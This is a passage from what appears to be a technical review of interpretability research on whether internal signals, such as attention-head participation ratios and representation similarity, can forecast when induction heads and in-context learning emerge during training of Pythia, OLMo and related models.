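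The general claim is weaker than this example because "at or before" counts a tie as a success. Given the overlap Xu reports between OLMoE's early and final circuits, two of its four final heads must already have qualified at the first checkpoint, so there was no earlier checkpoint at which their ratio could have risen. This contradicts Xu's statement in one passage that the ratio of all ten heads rose at least one checkpoint before they qualified. For the previous-token heads that Xu plotted, the ratio rose at the same checkpoint as selectivity in all three models.

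The claim also has no numerical threshold for an elevated ratio and no limit on how early the rise may come. One OLMo head had a selectivity of about 1 when the circuit first formed and reached 56 by the end of training. A rise in its ratio at almost any point in three trillion training tokens would count as a success, although most of that period came long after the model formed its first induction heads.

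### Heads that rise without becoming induction heads

All ten heads were chosen from the finished models, so the sample can't contain a false alarm, meaning a head whose ratio rises but which never becomes an induction head. A forecaster at 0.54 billion tokens would see 128 ratios in Pythia 1B, one per head, without knowing which to watch. To judge the signal, researchers need to know how many heads show a similar rise and how many of those become induction heads. Xu doesn't report these counts, but the code and data released with the paper should make it possible to compute them.

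Results in the same preprint suggest that the ratio would give many false alarms, because it also rose early in heads that became attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token whatever the text contains. In the sinks that Xu plotted, the ratio rose two to four checkpoints before the heads qualified as sinks. In the finished Pythia 1B, about 74 of the 128 heads are sinks and three are induction heads. If most sinks behave like the plotted ones, the ratio would rise early in about 25 future sinks for every future induction head.

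Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), provides the nearest thing to a count. It ranks the heads of three smaller models by how high their ratio was over the whole of training:

$$I = \sum_t \max(\text{PR}_t - 1,\, 0)\,\Delta\log(\text{tokens}_t).$$

The table classifies the 30 highest-ranked heads in each model by their most selective attention pattern.

| Main attention pattern | GPT-2-style model, 124M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
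|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Previous token | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Own position | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| First token | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| No clear pattern | 2 | 2 | 3 |

At most one in six of these heads is mainly an induction head. The ranking also misses many induction heads. In Pythia 410M, only three of the 11 heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50 are in the top 30. Some of those 11 heads also show another pattern more strongly. Xu acknowledges that the ratio indicates specialisation in general, and uses attention patterns to find out what each head specialises in.

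A ranking over the whole of training can't give early warning, but Xu also recorded when the top 30 heads of the 124M model first reached a ratio of 15. The induction heads did so between steps 800 and 1,000, the previous-token heads between 800 and 4,600, and the heads that attend to their own position between 800 and 2,400. The ratio alone therefore couldn't separate the three types at step 800. The narrow range for induction heads is also weak evidence about their timing, because this model's checkpoints are 200 steps apart.

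In Pythia models, some heads would set off such an alarm before training begins. Xu found that first-layer heads start with a ratio of about 60, which later falls to between 2 and 30. A rule based on each head's increase from its own minimum would avoid this problem, but it would need a threshold that works in more than one run.

### Thresholds across six seeds

An experiment with a much smaller model suggests that such a threshold may be hard to find. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter transformer from six random seeds on children's stories, some of which contained a secret code that the model later had to repeat. In the run from one seed, the ratio rose by about 20 or more in only four of the 128 heads. Removing those four from the trained model reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer made no difference.

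The ratio therefore found the right heads without labels. But the four heads had a ratio of about 2 at step 400, when accuracy was 5%, and above 21 by steps 800 to 1,000, when accuracy rose from 50% to 92%. In this run, the ratio seems to rise with accuracy more than ahead of it.

The size of the rise also differed between seeds. In two other seeds, the ratio of the selected heads rose by only 9 to 11. A threshold of 19, which separates the four heads in the first seed, would have missed every selected head in those two. Lowering the threshold to 9 would have added a fifth head, whose ratio rose by 12, in the first seed.

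These counts all concern individual heads. A forecast for a whole model could still work even if many heads rose for other reasons, as long as their rise reliably came before in-context learning. But all three models in the main panel formed induction heads, so those models don't test whether the ratio would stay low in a model that never forms them.

### The limits of checkpoint spacing

Even for L4·H4, the lead time is very uncertain. If a signal crosses its threshold between checkpoints $a_0$ and $a_1$, and the onset falls between $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$, then

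$$\tau_0 - a_1 \;\leq\; \text{lead time} \;\leq\; \tau_1 - a_0.$$

The ratio of L4·H4 rose between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and the head qualified between 1.07 and 6.29 billion. The ratio therefore rose about 0.5 to 6.2 billion tokens before the head qualified. Xu compares 0.54 with 6.29 billion and describes a twelvefold lead in token count, but the same data are consistent with any factor from 2 to 47.

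To check how noisy selectivity is, Xu also measured Pythia 1B at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and found a head with an induction selectivity of 125. So the model had at least one induction head by then, although the first ones appear at about 6 billion tokens in the preprint's main panel. If that head was L4·H4, its lead was at most 2 billion tokens.

Pythia has 154 public checkpoints per model, which allow a better test than the ten in this panel. The step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next up to step 512, and from step 1,000 there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The full set therefore has checkpoints at 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, where the panel has none between 1.07 and 6.29 billion. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues puts Pythia's onset at about 0.8 billion tokens, between steps 256 and 512, where the spacing is still coarse.

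A signal would have to lead in-context learning by about a factor of two for the lead to show up reliably in Pythia's checkpoints. In the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, K-composition led by a factor of at least four, so a similar gap would be visible in Pythia. Previous-token attention in the circuit heads led by a factor of only about 1.3, which is too small to show up reliably.

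The full set of checkpoints would also let researchers count false alarms among heads and set a threshold on one Pythia model before applying it to others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) shows that measurements on this scale are practical. It tracked attention heads that help resolve ambiguous words across all 154 checkpoints of nine Pythia-14M runs with different seeds.

But the Pythia suite can't easily show whether an earlier alarm means an earlier onset. Its models share a batch size and context length, so their onsets should come at similar times. The spread between seeds that Aoyama and colleagues found is also far smaller than the gap between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Several onsets could fall between the same two checkpoints, and researchers couldn't tell which came first.

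If released checkpoints are too far apart, researchers can resume training from one of them and save the weights more often. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a related intervention between steps 1,400 and 1,500, when induction heads emerged. The researchers replaced influential training samples in that interval with influential samples from earlier or later in training. Samples from every period promoted induction heads more than random ones did, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the interval.

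They conclude that induction heads form through steady accumulation, and that the sudden change doesn't depend on a few special samples. This would be consistent with hidden progress, but they don't identify an internal quantity that measures how much has accumulated.

For most other public models, the first checkpoints come too late. Aoyama and colleagues used only Pythia because the earliest OLMo checkpoint they considered came after 4 billion training tokens. The OLMo version in Xu's panel starts at 2 billion tokens, and OLMoE starts at 20 billion. Five OLMoE heads already qualified as induction heads at that checkpoint, so the order in which their signals appeared cannot be determined.

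### Turnover in the induction circuit

Xu also found that many of the first induction heads later stopped being induction heads. The paper measures the overlap between the early and final circuits by dividing the number of heads in both by the number in either. The overlap is 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

In Pythia, this corresponds to five early heads and three final ones, with two in common:

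$$\frac{2}{5+3-2} = 0.33.$$

In OLMoE, two of the five early heads remained in the final set of four. The selectivities of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. OLMo kept its early head, and its overlap is low only because two more heads joined later.

To find out whether the lost heads still mattered, Xu removed them at different checkpoints. Removing the three lost heads from Pythia when the circuit first formed cut accuracy on the test sequences by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them from the finished model made almost no difference, because they had become attention sinks. (The size of the first drop also means that the early model completed at least 10% of the sequences correctly, compared with 4% for the finished one.)

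In OLMoE, however, a head can lose its induction pattern and still contribute to the model's performance. One head whose selectivity fell from 156 to 1 had started to attend to the earlier copy of A instead of the B that followed it, but removing it from the finished model lowered the score by 3.1 points. Another head attended to earlier copies throughout training and never showed the induction pattern, yet removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

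In Xu's interpretation, finding the earlier copy is a step in the induction circuit. But the standard circuit doesn't need a head that attends to that copy, so the result may fit better with the position-shifting mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

Turnover is a problem for any indicator tied to particular heads. Researchers who trace the three final heads of Pythia 1B backwards miss three of the five heads in the early circuit and include one that joined later, whose slow development gives no information about the original onset. Using the highest score across all heads avoids this problem.

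The circuit can also stay the same for long periods. Xu reports that the same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after the 124M model continued training on another collection of web text. That model was already well trained, though, so the result doesn't show how stable its circuit was soon after the onset. Each of the three larger models has only one training run, so other runs might lose or keep different heads.

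### Repetition and collapse early in training

Gopalani and Hu looked for a signal that doesn't require any particular head. They call the early repetition in their arithmetic model's outputs repetition bias, and the near-parallel vectors behind those outputs representation collapse. They measure repetition by the share of output tokens that equal the next one, and collapse by the average cosine similarity between the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ at different output positions:

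$$\cos_{ij} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert\,\lVert h_j \rVert}.$$

A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. In the arithmetic model, the similarity rose to about 0.95 and began to fall between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was still barely improving. Attention to the correct positions increased as the similarity fell, and the loss dropped later.

The two were also causally linked. When Gopalani and Hu strengthened attention at the correct positions from the start of training, similarity peaked at only about 0.6.

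The tests used Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Each model generated eight tokens in response to each of 100 school science questions. The average similarity between the final-layer vectors for those tokens was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers consisted of a single repeated token, such as a line break.

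OLMo-2 7B showed a similar pattern. Its similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the first available checkpoint, and 0.43 at step 600. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) equates 10,000 steps of this model with 42 billion tokens, so the two checkpoints come at about 0.63 billion and 2.5 billion tokens.

Gopalani and Hu report no measure of in-context learning for these language models, so the decline could have come before in-context learning, after it or at the same time. If the 4.2 million tokens in each OLMo-2 update consist of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives an onset at about 1.1 billion tokens. This is between the same two checkpoints as the decline, so measuring in-context learning directly at both might not show which came first.

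Falling similarity is also unlikely to be specific to in-context learning. A model that has learned only which words commonly follow each other can generate text without repeating one token, and its internal vectors probably become more varied too. One-layer models would again be a good control. The measure requires only a few hundred generated tokens, so testing it on every early Pythia checkpoint would take little compute.

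### Other measurements on public checkpoints

Researchers appear to have closely followed only two parts of the standard circuit, induction heads and previous-token attention, across public checkpoints. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) measured previous-token attention in different seeds of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In larger models, it appeared earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

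This makes the measure harder to use as a warning. If the onset of induction heads doesn't depend on model size, as the results of Aoyama and colleagues suggest, the lead time must grow with model size. A forecaster who learned the lead time from Pythia-14M would predict the onset too early for Pythia-410M.

The timing of other components seems to depend less on model size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Specialised heads, such as those that copy a name or continue a sequence, emerged after similar numbers of tokens in models of different sizes. This mainly helps the simplest forecast, which uses the token count at which a component emerged in one model to predict when it will emerge in the next.

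No published study appears to have tracked K-composition or the local learning coefficient through the onset of in-context learning in a released language model's checkpoints. None appears to have used an internal signal to forecast the onset before its timing was known.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tested OLMo-2 models on prompts that used either two labels twice each or four labels once each. Both models could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint measured, after 21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B. Abilities that emerge later may be easier to forecast from public checkpoints.

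When no label was repeated, the 1B model still answered with a label in 60% to 73% of prompts at the first three checkpoints, but in only 3% to 17% at the last three. It learned not to give a label in most of these prompts somewhere between 315 and 839 billion training tokens. Because the onset is this late, researchers have hundreds of billions of tokens in which to set an alarm rule and test it on later checkpoints.
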